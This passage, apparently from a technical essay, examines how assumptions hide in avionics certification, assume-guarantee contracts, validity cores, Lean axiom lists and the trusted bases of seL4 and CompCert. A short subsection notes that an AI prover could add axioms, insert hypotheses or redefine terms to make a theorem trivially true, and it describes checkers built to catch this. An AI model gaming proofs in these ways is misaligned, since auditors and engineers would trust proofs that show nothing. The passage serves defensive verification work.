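Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus verifies every assumption made for a proof, but they do not list any. They also say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because a tool can repeat the proofs when the code changes. They give no figures for the saving, and one of their co-authors is an Airbus engineer. At Airbus the high-level requirements are informal, so the company tests the integrated software against them, including its timing and its behaviour on the hardware. The formal chain therefore covers only the steps from low-level requirements to code.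 Engineers have already used any assumptions about weather, runways or pilots by the time they write a contract.

Dassault Aviation has used proof experimentally since 2004 on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. A generator produces the C code from a graphical model, in units of roughly 50,000 lines. The goal is to show that the software is robust, meaning that it continues to operate correctly with abnormal inputs. The engineers state a few hundred assertions in the model, mostly limits on the values a function may receive. Abstract interpretation proves about 85 percent of the assertions, and theorem provers deal with the rest. The analysis takes about a person-month to set up and then saves about a person-month per release.

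Dassault takes an unusual approach to assumptions. Its engineers represent abnormal conditions by widening the input intervals and make no other assumptions about the inputs. The tool relies only on the assumptions needed for consistent arithmetic on the target hardware. Each assumption removed from the proof is one less for an auditor to check. But an interval can only detect out-of-range readings. If the incubator's sensor read five degrees low, the reading would usually fall well inside any sensible interval, and the software would respond correctly to that reading even though it was wrong.

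Replacing unit tests with proofs loses little information about the world, because unit tests never involved physical conditions such as those on a runway. Integration tests might reveal more. Dassault runs its control laws with pilots and real hardware in the loop, and a pilot might object to something that no requirement mentions. But when a simulator represents the air and the runway, the results depend on how the simulator models them.

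Airbus originally had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative method of compliance. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a project report in NASA's archive, notes that DO-333 removed the need for that justification, but the report also identifies obstacles to qualifying the tools. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes an approach very similar to Airbus's, in which developers write low-level requirements as contracts in the SPARK language and claim credit for reduced testing. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so its guide shows that this approach is available, but not how many companies use it.

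### The intended function and the world

DO-178C gives little explanation of why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway (2012), in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, began by asking which assumptions the guidance relies on. The work later led to a Federal Aviation Administration report, Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*. In his draft for Level D, Holloway reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

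- Claim: the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
- Reason: the software is correct with respect to the system requirements allocated to it.
- Support: the high-level requirements satisfy the system requirements, and the object code satisfies the high-level requirements.
- Assumption: the allocated system requirements are valid and sufficient for the intended function.

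Another assumption is that someone assigned the right level to the software. Holloway defines an assumption as a statement that an argument relies on without showing it to be true. The step from correct software to safe software, which he had to infer from the text, also needs adequate safety work outside DO-178C, a sensible allocation of requirements to software, and a safety analysis of any derived requirements. He separates this main argument from others about how much confidence it deserves. Of the 71 Level A objectives, he expected 21 to belong to the main argument, 36 to the arguments about confidence and 14 to the context. Test coverage of statements is among the 36, because software can be correct even if some of its lines never ran in a test.

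The Warsaw landing shows what the argument does not cover. Suppose developers had used DO-333 to verify the A320's reverser logic, starting from the rule in the accident report that reverse thrust requires compressed shock absorbers on both main legs. The formal version of that rule is easy to get right, because two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations and the rule specifies an output for each. The output depends, as it should, on those two inputs and perhaps the crew's lever. The assumptions concern the signals and the processor, and engineers can justify them. All four replacement activities succeed and the proof is sound, but the reversers still do not deploy for nine seconds.

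The false assumption, that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both main legs, enters when "reverse thrust works on the ground" is turned into a rule about shock absorbers. Systems engineers would normally write that rule before the software developers start. A trace link from the high-level requirement to its parent at least leads an auditor towards the right people. But if the system requirement already mentions only shock absorbers, the link stops there, and the word "runway" may not appear anywhere in the software documents.

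Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a fatality to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. The Warsaw accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 would not count against that record, because in each case the software broadly met its requirements. Moy and Ledinot also observe that errors in systems already in service tend to lie in the requirements, and that formal methods cannot establish whether the software requirements capture what the whole system needs for safety.

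The older tests did not fill this gap either. Rockwell Collins' slides *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) give testing two purposes: to show that the software satisfies its requirements, and to show with high confidence that developers have removed errors that could cause unacceptable failures. The system safety assessment determines which failures are unacceptable, so if it omits a crosswind landing on a wet runway, engineers have no reason to consider one in their tests or proofs. Systems engineers validate the assumptions behind system requirements under a separate guideline, ARP4754B.

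## Contracts that state assumptions next to guarantees

The A320 rule that reverse thrust requires weight on both main legs omits the conditions under which it serves its purpose. An auditor has to look for those conditions in another document, if anyone wrote them down. A contract puts these conditions with the rule. It is a pair C = (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's environment and G is what the component guarantees as long as A holds.

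Airbus's function contracts state a precondition as the assumption and a postcondition as the guarantee. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to early logics for reasoning about programs and to Design by Contract, a programming technique that Bertrand Meyer popularised. In the European research project SPEEDS, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general version for systems with physical parts. The motive was partly commercial, since manufacturers buy subsystems from suppliers and, according to the 2018 book, costly rework often begins with an incomplete description of the conditions in which a part will operate.

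### Refinement and composition

The assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible history of the system's variables. An environment is legal if all its behaviours lie in A. A component implements the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. The contract does not restrict behaviours outside A, so replacing G with "G or not-A" does not change which components implement it. The result is the contract's saturated form. The definitions below apply to saturated contracts.

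A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if A implies A′ and G′ implies G. A component that meets C′ must therefore work in every environment that C allows and guarantee at least as much. Suppose an incubator thermostat's contract assumes that the air warms by at most 1°F a minute and guarantees that the air will warm by no more than 0.1°F before the heat command changes. A faster thermostat that gives the same guarantee for air warming at up to 2°F a minute refines this contract. One that needs the air to warm by less than 0.5°F a minute does not, even if its guarantee is tighter. A program can check whether a refinement link holds, unlike FRET's parent-child links.

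Composition gives the contract of two components working together:

G = G₁ ∧ G₂

A = (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂)

The slides *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) derive the second line as the weakest A such that A and G₂ together imply A₁, and A and G₁ together imply A₂. Each component's guarantee can thus help to meet the other's assumption. The part after "or" covers behaviours in which some component has broken its guarantee. The assumption does not have to exclude these, because compliant components never produce them. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the composition as the strongest contract that a system satisfies if its components meet theirs individually.

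### The runway example with two components

The textbook version of the Warsaw landing can be split between a wheel sensor, which produces a ground signal, and a controller, which makes reverse thrust available.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor | a: the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | b: the ground signal is on if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway |
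| Controller | b | c: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway |

The saturated guarantees are a ⇒ b and b ⇒ c. The composed assumption is

(a ∧ b) ∨ ¬((a ⇒ b) ∧ (b ⇒ c)) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c) = a ∨ (b ∧ ¬c).

The second part, b ∧ ¬c, describes a controller that received a correct signal and broke its guarantee. The environment cannot cause this, because it sets neither the signal nor the reversers. (The signal is an internal variable, which *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes as one that connects the components.) So the environment can be sure of satisfying the composed assumption only by satisfying a. If a holds, the two guarantees give b and then c, which is the textbook requirement.

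The sensor's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption, leaving only the sensor's own assumption. This is a residual assumption, one that no component's guarantee discharges, so evidence about the world must support it. Aquaplaning makes it false. When the wheels slide without turning, the sensor's guarantee no longer applies because its assumption has failed, and the controller's guarantee no longer applies because its signal is wrong. The pilots therefore have no reverse thrust, even though both suppliers have met their contracts.

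In a system with hundreds of components, most assumptions concern other components, and composition removes those that a neighbour guarantees. This leaves an auditor with a much shorter list of claims about the world that no supplier has undertaken to make true. Jackson's distinction between optative and indicative statements fits this division, because a supplier must make a discharged assumption true, whereas an auditor must check whether a remaining one is true. Discharging an assumption can also require a new one about the wider environment. The incubator's designers, for example, could guarantee the limit on warming that the thermostat assumes only by assuming something about the room, such as the absence of direct sunlight.

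A sensor supplier knows about wheels and might decline to say anything about runways. It could offer a contract that assumes nothing and guarantees that the signal is on if and only if the wheels turn. The formula then gives "b, or the signal disagrees with the wheels". With a compliant sensor, this again requires a, an assumption that neither supplier wrote down.

It does so only because the controller's contract mentions the runway. If that contract guaranteed only that reverse thrust follows the signal, neither contract would mention the runway. The composition would then have no residual assumptions, and it would guarantee that reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheels turn. An auditor should therefore check that the composed contract refines one that states the original requirement. In this example the check would fail, because the composed contract would not refine a contract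 that guarantees c without any assumption.

### Tools for contracts on real designs

Pacti is a tool that composes contracts and performs other operations on them. Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, applied it to a spacecraft rendezvous mission and an aircraft's heat management system. The variables in its contracts can be physical quantities as well as software values, so an assumption about temperature can appear beside one about data (*Pacti*, 2023).

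AGREE works on designs in AADL, a standard language for describing the architecture of embedded systems. Engineers attach a contract to each component, and AGREE checks that a component's contract follows from the contracts of its subcomponents. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), a case study on urban air mobility, explains that the tool translates the model into the Lustre language and passes it to a model checker. AGREE checks one level of the design at a time, so it doesn't have to analyse the whole system at once.

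AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts. Developers usually check this by testing or reading the code, and *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that an error in these checks can make AGREE's result wrong. An auditor needs the evidence that each of these components meets its contract, as well as the list of residual assumptions.

A related check, realizability, tests whether any component could meet a contract's guarantees for every input its assumptions permit. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports a test on a flight control system with four redundant computers, designed for a NASA aircraft simulation. One component had 17 requirements in English. One requirement set an output gain to 1 after a certain failure, and another set the same gain to 0 after a different failure. If both failures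 occurred, no component could comply. The engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalised them had all missed this, and the tool produced a counterexample. Engineers could resolve such a conflict by giving one failure priority or by assuming that the two never occur together. The second choice would add an assumption to the auditor's list.

FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements in structured English, can generate contracts for CoCoSim, which attaches them to Simulink diagrams, a common format for control systems. The model checker Kind 2 then checks the diagram against the contracts. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) notes that FRET can also generate runtime monitors, which check a property while the system operates, but cannot translate requirements for theorem provers such as Event-B. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025)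 lists variable mapping among the steps engineers still do by hand. The mapping records which signal in the diagram a word in the requirement refers to, as Jackson's designations do, so a wrong entry would make the contract refer to the wrong signal.

Benveniste and his co-authors argue that thinking about assumptions exposes incompatibilities early, and they report that industrial partners in SPEEDS said contracts substantially improved requirements. Those partners belonged to the project that developed the method, so their judgement is weaker evidence than a comparison of teams with and without contracts would be.

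### Handing a proof's assumptions to tests

SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language whose tools prove properties of one subprogram (a procedure or function) at a time. To analyse a subprogram, the tools read only the contracts of the subprograms it calls, so each proof assumes that those subprograms satisfy their contracts. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit Assumptions*, point out that verification tools tend to report what they have proved without the assumptions behind it. This omission matters because developers never prove the whole program in industrial projects.

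The paper's main example is a system it calls Project X, built by Altran UK. One of its programs has 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of C, and the SPARK tools cannot analyse the C. The team listed ten assumptions that the SPARK proofs made about each C function and chose a way to check each assumption. Software generated the matching data types for both languages from a single description. An automated checker confirmed that variables had initial values, and the team tested for run-time errors. Reviewers and testers together checked whether each function did what its SPARK contract said. The paper describes the approach as reliable, but maintaining the paperwork through several redesigns was slow and expensive.

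They propose that each tool should output its results as implications,

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → C,

in which C is a claim and each Aᵢ is an assumption it depends on. A program can chain these together and list the unverified assumptions behind any claim, or the claims that fall if an assumption proves invalid. For example, the claim that a subprogram respects its contract depends on the same claim about every subprogram it calls. If one of those is in C, the assumption stays open until a reviewer or tester deals with it.

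Testing can close some of these gaps because contracts in SPARK 2014 are executable. A tester can run the code with its contracts switched on, and any violation shows up as a failed check. Tests cover only the inputs tried, so a claim that depends on a tested assumption is weaker than one proved throughout. Preconditions are harder to test, because the tester must find every call to the proved subprogram and show that each respects its precondition. Kanig and his co-authors leave open how much testing is enough when such a call lies deep inside other code. They also exclude the correctness of the verification tool, the compiler and the hardware. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests that executable contracts can help with the compiler. If the compiler changed the meaning of the code, contracts already proved for the source would very probably fail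 during integration tests. Moy, who manages SPARK at AdaCore, also wrote that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333.

*Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) applies a similar idea to automatic code checkers that take deliberate shortcuts. It records each shortcut as an explicit assumption for tests or other tools to cover. In the paper's experiments, combining static checking with testing found more errors and proved more properties than either did alone.

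The assumptions in these schemes concern code, with one exception. SPARK lets a programmer insert an assumption into a program. Kanig and his co-authors show a counter that could in theory exceed the largest integer, with an assumption that it is still below the limit and the explanation "system is rebooted every day". If the counter uses 32 bits and goes up a thousand times a second, it overflows after almost 25 days, so a daily reboot is more than enough. The tool uses only the formula about the counter, not the explanation. Neither includes the rate at which the counter rises, which is needed for the explanation to support the formula. Kanig and his co-authors want tools to list such assumptions for review, which would let someone who knows the operators ask whether they really reboot the system every day.

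### How contracts can mislead

An assumption that contradicts itself has no legal environment, and Benveniste and his co-authors call a contract with such an assumption incompatible. Every component implements it. Once saturated, its guarantee permits every behaviour, and *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) places it at the top of the refinement order, so every other contract refines it. The wheel sensor's contract would become incompatible if an engineer added aquaplaning to its assumption without removing a. A tool can check for this by searching for one behaviour that satisfies the assumption. This check would not catch the false assumption that runways are always dry, because some runways are dry.

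Circular reasoning produces a less obvious error. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) describes two components, w and v, which each assume that their inputs are positive and guarantee that their outputs are positive. If they are connected in a loop, each guarantee seems to satisfy the other's assumption. But if both components simply pass on what they receive, the loop can carry −1 forever without either breaking its contract. AGREE avoids the error by putting the subcomponents in a fixed order that limits which guarantees can support each assumption. The circular reasoning would be sound if v's output reached w one step later and the first value were positive, because each positive value would then guarantee that the next was positive.

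The composition formula also avoids this mistake. For w and v it leaves the assumption that at least one of the two outputs is positive, which nothing outside the loop can ensure. The mistake can happen when an engineer composes the contracts by hand, using a table to tick off each assumption against a matching guarantee. Both rows would be ticked, and the list of residual assumptions would be empty.

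A contract also cannot refer to a quantity missing from its interface. In AGREE, assumptions are about a component's inputs and guarantees are about its outputs. The wheel sensor's input is the rotation of a wheel, so its contract could not contain a, which refers to the aircraft's movement along the runway. Engineers would have to state a for the whole system or give the sensor an input that it does not physically have. Some versions of the theory allow contracts to refer to variables outside the component, but a contract with no variable for standing water can still only state a without qualification, and an auditor reading it has to think of the water unaided.

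Shared variable names can also mislead. In *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021), composition connects components whose variables have the same name. Suppose the sensor team uses "on ground" to mean that the wheels are turning, and the controller team uses it to mean that the aircraft is on the runway. The names match, so the sensor's guarantee appears to discharge the controller's assumption, and the assumption linking the two meanings is never listed.

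Information can also move out of the assumption when teams merge contracts for the same component, for example one about its function and one about its timing. Merging joins the two assumptions with "or" and the two guarantees with "and". The 2015 slides call this inadequate in practice, because if the two contracts share no variables, the merged assumption allows every environment. The original conditions remain in the saturated guarantees, so an auditor who reads only the assumptions would miss them.

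## Reading the assumptions out of a finished proof

A handwritten trace link records an engineer's belief that one item depends on another. Once a tool has proved a requirement, it can identify the clauses the proof depended on and generate the links itself.

Suppose the designers of a new aircraft choose a stricter spoiler rule than the A320's. Their specification, S, is that the spoilers deploy if and only if there are wheel pulses and the landing-gear struts are compressed. The world model contains four assumptions:

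- A1: in flight, there are no wheel pulses.
- A2: in flight, the struts are not compressed.
- A3: on the runway, there are wheel pulses.
- A4: on the runway, the struts are compressed.

The designers want to prove two requirements: the spoilers never deploy in flight, and they do deploy on the runway. Assumptions A1 and A3 are separate because aquaplaning makes only A3 false.

### Validity cores

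In *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) treat a model as a list of clauses. An inductive validity core is any subset of the clauses that is enough to prove a given safety property. A core is minimal if no proper subset of it is enough.

Their simplest algorithm removes one clause at a time and retries the proof. For "no deployment in flight", it starts with S and all four assumptions. The proof still succeeds without A1, because A2 and S rule out deployment, so the algorithm drops A1. Removing A2 as well makes the proof fail, so the algorithm puts A2 back. A3 and A4 are unnecessary, and S is essential, so the result is {S, A2}. One pass is enough, because a proof that fails with some set of clauses also fails with any subset of it. The result depends on the order of removal. If the algorithm had tried removing A2 first,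 it would have returned {S, A1}.

Retrying the proof for every clause is slow, so it helps to shorten the list first. The tool uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, to check the clauses together with the opposite of the requirement, "the aircraft is in flight and the spoilers are deployed". The solver finds that they cannot all be true and returns a subset that is already contradictory, known as an unsatisfiable core. This might be S, A1, A3 and the opposite of the requirement. Solvers do not guarantee the smallest such subset, so A3 may be in the core even if the proof does not need it.

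The spoiler rule has no memory, but most control software does, so a proof about such software has to cover every possible sequence of steps. Model checkers often do this by induction. They show that the property holds at the start, and that if it has held for the last *k* steps it will hold at the next one. The induction may need lemmas, which the model checker finds automatically. The faster algorithm of Ghassabani and colleagues starts from such a proof. It finds the smallest *k* that works, discards lemmas that the property does not need, and uses unsatisfiable cores to narrow down the remaining clauses. It does not look for different lemmas that might need fewer clauses, so its result is only nearly minimal. A combined version then tries dropping the remaining clauses one at a time, retrying the whole proof each time. This guarantees a minimal core if the process ends, but it may not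 end, because deciding whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking.

They implemented the algorithms for JKind, the model checker that AGREE uses, and tried them on 476 models with a provable property. Most were small benchmarks, and 81 were larger models from projects that included avionics and medical devices. With the solver Z3, the fast algorithm added an average of 17 percent to proof time. Its cores were about 21 percent larger than the minimal ones on average, but more than eight times as large in the worst case. Dropping clauses one at a time from the full model exceeded the one-hour limit on 19 models, and the combined version exceeded it on nine.

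They also compared the cores with slices, which keep every equation whose result could feed into the property. Slices were about five times as large as the cores from the fast algorithm. In one of their examples, a filter combines its input with its previous output using some function *f*, then adds the absolute value of the result to a running total. The property is that the total is never negative, which holds whatever *f* does. A slice includes *f* because the total is computed from it, but the core leaves it out. An engineer who had meant the property to check that *f* was right could see from the core that it does not.

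### Needed by every proof, by some or by none

A single minimal core can mislead an auditor. The list {S, A2} suggests that safety in flight depends on the struts and has nothing to do with the wheels. Ghassabani and colleagues therefore propose working with all the minimal cores, an approach they call complete traceability. They had described it in a short paper led by Murugesan, also in 2016. The poster *Inductive Validity Cores for Formal Verification*, by Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, defines the three resulting groups. If AIVC(r) is the collection of all minimal cores for a requirement r, then

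MUST(r) = ⋂ AIVC(r)

MAY(r) = ⋃ AIVC(r) without MUST(r)

and every other clause is irrelevant to r. In other words, a MUST clause is in every minimal core, and a MAY clause is in some but not all. "No deployment in flight" has two minimal cores, {S, A1} and {S, A2}, while "deployment on the runway" has only {S, A3, A4}.

| Clause | No deployment in flight | Deployment on the runway |
|---|---|---|
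| S: the spoiler rule | MUST | MUST |
| A1: no pulses in flight | MAY | Irrelevant |
| A2: struts not compressed in flight | MAY | Irrelevant |
| A3: pulses on the runway | Irrelevant | MUST |
| A4: struts compressed on the runway | Irrelevant | MUST |

The designers required both signals to make deployment in flight less likely. As the table shows, the proof that the spoilers deploy on the runway therefore fails if either A3 or A4 is false. At Warsaw, aquaplaning could have made A3 false, and the light load on the left leg did make A4 false. An auditor with little time should ask for evidence about those two assumptions first.

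Although A1 and A2 are each classed as MAY, they are not optional, because the spoilers can deploy in flight if both are false. A single cause could make both false, such as a fault in a computer that reads both sensors. The cores show that there are two proofs, but not whether the two would fail together.

The grouping also depends on how the modeller divides the model into clauses. In her doctoral thesis, *Inductive Validity Cores*, Ghassabani (2018) suggests that an empty MUST set means the designers have met a requirement in several ways, as expected in a fault-tolerant system. In the table, S is a MUST clause for flight only because it is a single clause. The modeller could have split it into "deploy only with pulses", "deploy only with compressed struts" and "deploy with both". The two proofs would then have no clause in common, and the MUST set would be empty.

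This sorting improves on hand-written links when an assumption is stated but not used. If the Warsaw team's unused sentence about standing water is a clause of the model, the tool classes it as irrelevant, even if an engineer has linked it to a requirement. The sorting also handles redundant safeguards better than a test of whether the proof fails without them. The incubator's extra clause turned the heat off above the alarm limit, which REQ-MHS-3 already did. If one of the requirements were "the heat is off above the alarm limit", either clause could prove it, so both would be MAY clauses and neither would look untraceable.

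Finding all the cores takes much longer than finding one. In the poster's measurements, proofs took 1.3 seconds on average, and extracting one nearly minimal core took less than a tenth of a second. Finding every minimal core took 59 seconds on average and almost 40 minutes in the worst case. The MUST set had 11.6 clauses on average, compared with 12.2 for a single minimal core, so most of the clauses in a single core are usually indispensable. But in one model only 13 percent of the minimal core was.

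AGREE uses validity cores to trace a system's requirements to those of its components. Ghassabani notes that the axioms in the proof of a system requirement include both the components' requirements and assumptions about the whole system. An auditor can therefore see which of the system's residual assumptions each requirement relies on.

### Warnings in program verifiers

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its programmers write preconditions and postconditions, as SPARK's do. A post on proof dependencies from Dafny (2023) describes two warnings that come from the same kind of analysis. One appears when no proof needed a particular assumption. The other appears when the verifier completed a proof without using the goal, which means the assumptions contradict each other.

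The second warning could catch the mistake of an engineer who added aquaplaning to the world model without removing the claim it contradicts, since the contradiction proves any requirement without S. However, the verifier might return the ordinary proof instead, which would trigger no warning. A search for all minimal cores would find both proofs, and an auditor should be suspicious of one that does not use S.

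*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a tool that sorts the parts of a Dafny program into three groups. Some help to prove a postcondition, others help only with side checks (for example, that an index is within range), and the rest do neither. The paper's example of the second group is a precondition that a cylinder's radius is not negative. The proof does not need it, because the square of a negative number is positive, but it stops other code from passing in a meaningless radius.

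They tested the tool on programs that GPT-4 and PaLM-2, two models from 2023, had written and that people had already rated. When it used minimized cores, it agreed with the human ratings on whether preconditions were needed in 161 of 167 cases. It did less well at finding weak postconditions, which guarantee less than the programmer intended, because the proof of a weak postcondition can still use every line of the program. Every postcondition it flagged was weak, but it flagged only 13 of the 34 that people had rated weak.

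### Axiom lists in proof assistants

In a proof assistant, people write proofs that a small program called the kernel checks. Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, records the axioms behind each theorem so that people can audit them (Lean Language Reference, *Axioms*), and the command `#print axioms` lists them. When Palmskog (2019) asked on Lean's forum for an equivalent of `Print Assumptions`, a command in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), another user pointed him to `#print axioms`. The Dafny manual lists `dafny audit`, which serves a similar purpose.

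Three standard axioms of logic and mathematics commonly appear in Lean's list. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, if any other axiom appears, the theorem is only as good as that axiom. The entry `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. This entry is useful because the editor shows a double check mark next to a theorem even if it relies on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. Since version 4.29, Lean has also added a separate axiom for each result that a proof takes from running compiled code, so the list shows where the proof relies on the compiler.

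If the modeller states A3 as an axiom, it appears in the list. This prompts the reader to check A3 but does not show that it is true. Even CompCert, a verified C compiler, has had false axioms. The modeller can also write A3 in ways that keep it off the list.

| How the modeller writes A3 | In the axiom list? | Where an auditor would find it |
|---|---|---|
| As an axiom | Yes | In the list |
| As a hypothesis: "if A3 holds, then…" | No | In the statement of the theorem |
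| As part of the definition of a landing | No | In the definition, perhaps in another file |

A discussion on Lean Zulip (2022), the project's chat forum, contains a small example of the hypothesis case. A lemma assumes that 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4, and `#print axioms` reports that it uses no axioms. The report is correct because the lemma states only that the conclusion follows from the hypothesis, which a reader of the lemma can at least see.

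An assumption built into a definition is harder to spot. In Lean, a modeller can define a type "landing" that contains only landings in which A3 and A4 hold, then prove that the spoilers deploy on the runway in every landing, with no hypothesis about wheels or struts and no extra axiom. A flight that aquaplanes is not a "landing", so the theorem does not apply to it. Defining "on the runway" as "both struts are compressed", the misstatement described for Warsaw, also removes A4 from the list.

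### Proofs written by AI systems

An AI system that has to prove deployment on the runway could add an axiom, slip a hypothesis into the statement, or change a definition until the theorem becomes easy. The Lean reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious code, and it lists "unaligned AI" among the risks that justify its strictest check. It gives no figures for how often AI systems take such shortcuts.

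`#print axioms` detects only added axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* checklist warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers or their operations and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. In a Lean Zulip discussion (2025), a contributor pointed out that the command is itself user-interface code that may contain bugs. The discussion included a proposal for an independent checker that would list the axioms and compare the theorem with a reference copy. Banning extra axioms would be too strict because they have legitimate uses. CombiBench, a set of test problems, uses them in some of its statements.

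The tool comparator now does much of this. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the proposed proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot reach the rest of the computer, and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both, and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge. It also has a list of permitted axioms, which in the sample on Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* page contains only the three standard ones. Faster checks, such as Axiom Math's online service *verify_proof*, offer less protection. *verify_proof* also compares a proof with a given statement, but its documentation warns that a creative adversary could make an invalid proof appear valid, and recommends isolated tools for untrusted code.

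For a proof about an aircraft, an auditor could write A3 and A4 into the challenge as hypotheses. Comparator would then reject the result if an AI system added "the runway is dry" to them. But comparator does not check whether the challenge is right. If the auditor copies in the modeller's definition of a landing, which leaves out aquaplaning, comparator will accept a valid proof of the theorem. The Lean reference recommends that anyone who doubts what a theorem means investigate its statement and every definition it refers to.

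## Assumption lists of verified software and the bugs found since

Commands such as `#print axioms` list only what a modeller has stated as an axiom. A proof about software on a real computer also depends on the processor, often on the compiler, and on any unverified code. The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. For a few well-known programs, it has been described in ordinary prose that an auditor can read as an assumption list. People have used and tested these programs for years, so the lists can be compared with the defects found.

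### The seL4 kernel's seven assumptions

A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The developers of seL4, a small kernel, proved that its C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. On some processors, further proofs extend this to the binary code and show that one program cannot read or change another's data without permission.

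The table compares seL4's current assumption list, *What the Proofs Assume*, with an older one, *The Proof*. The older list is an archived page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

| Item | Current assumption | Older list |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct | About 600 lines |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | It works "according to specification" |
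| Hardware management | The assembly code manages the caches and stored address translations correctly, so they do not affect the kernel's behaviour | Much the same |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a correct initial state | The same |
| Virtual memory | Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs | The same |
| DMA (direct memory access) | Only the processor and its memory management unit access memory directly | The same, with a plan to remove it |
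| Side channels | The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak | The same |

Proof has removed one large assumption from the list, that the compiler and linker work correctly. The 2009 proof only reached the C code, but an automatic tool now proves that the binary matches the C code, provided that the developers use suitable compiler settings and a supported processor type. Proof may not explain the drop in assembly code, since developers can also rewrite assembly in C.

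The DMA item concerns devices, such as network cards, that can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make one overwrite the kernel. Trustworthy Systems reported work to eliminate the assumption with a special ARM memory unit, but the current list still contains it. The current list also adds a warning to this item that, on some processors, a driver that writes to a read-only hardware register may halt the whole system. The developers now require such drivers to be verified, or to go through a verified component that checks each access.

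### How exhaustive the list is

The seL4 developers call their list exhaustive and argue that an auditor can check a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. The entry for virtual memory is an exception. Virtual memory hardware translates the addresses a program uses into physical ones, which can affect how the kernel itself reads memory. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the team justified this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. No theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient, and the developers write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". The list could therefore still be missing an assumption about virtual memory, even though it has an entry for it.

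Other assumptions are complete because they are broad. "The hardware works as the formal model predicts" covers every discrepancy between a chip and the model, including a memory bit changed by a cosmic ray. The newer wording is an improvement, because a chip can meet its manufacturer's specification and still differ from the model. But an auditor needs the model and someone who knows the chip to check the assumption.

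The developers know that the side-channel assumption is false. The hardware model leaves out timing, and a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers say that the confidentiality proof is still valid, but that its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. This is a weaker theorem, which is reasonable as long as readers know about it. However, the project's summary of its proofs states that seL4 stops applications from learning each other's information, with no exception for timing. Readers have to follow the link to the assumptions to find the exception.

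Some conditions are in neither version of the list because they are part of the theorems. Integrity, for example, holds only if the system's designers have not given isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between scheduling domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs in separate time slots, but not between arbitrary threads. In some configurations, a verified program sets up the system to match a description that the system's designers write. The program's proof covers part of the assumption, but the designers must still get the description right.

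seL4's assumption list has been a good guide to where defects occur. The project reports no functional defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, despite years of deployment and hundreds of tests for every change. In that time its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. All three classes are on the list or were on it before binary verification. The project gives no counts and does not describe the defects, so readers cannot tell whether anyone found them by reading the list. It heavily tests the code behind the assumptions, and also tests verified code to check that the specification is what the developers intended.

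### CompCert's trusted parts

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. Its Coq proof shows that if it successfully compiles a program that has no undefined behaviour, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof. The two projects use different logics, and he could not be certain that they make the same assumptions about what C means.

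Monniaux and Boulmé, who work on a variant of the CompCert compiler, note that nobody had previously published a detailed technical account of what CompCert's proof takes on trust.

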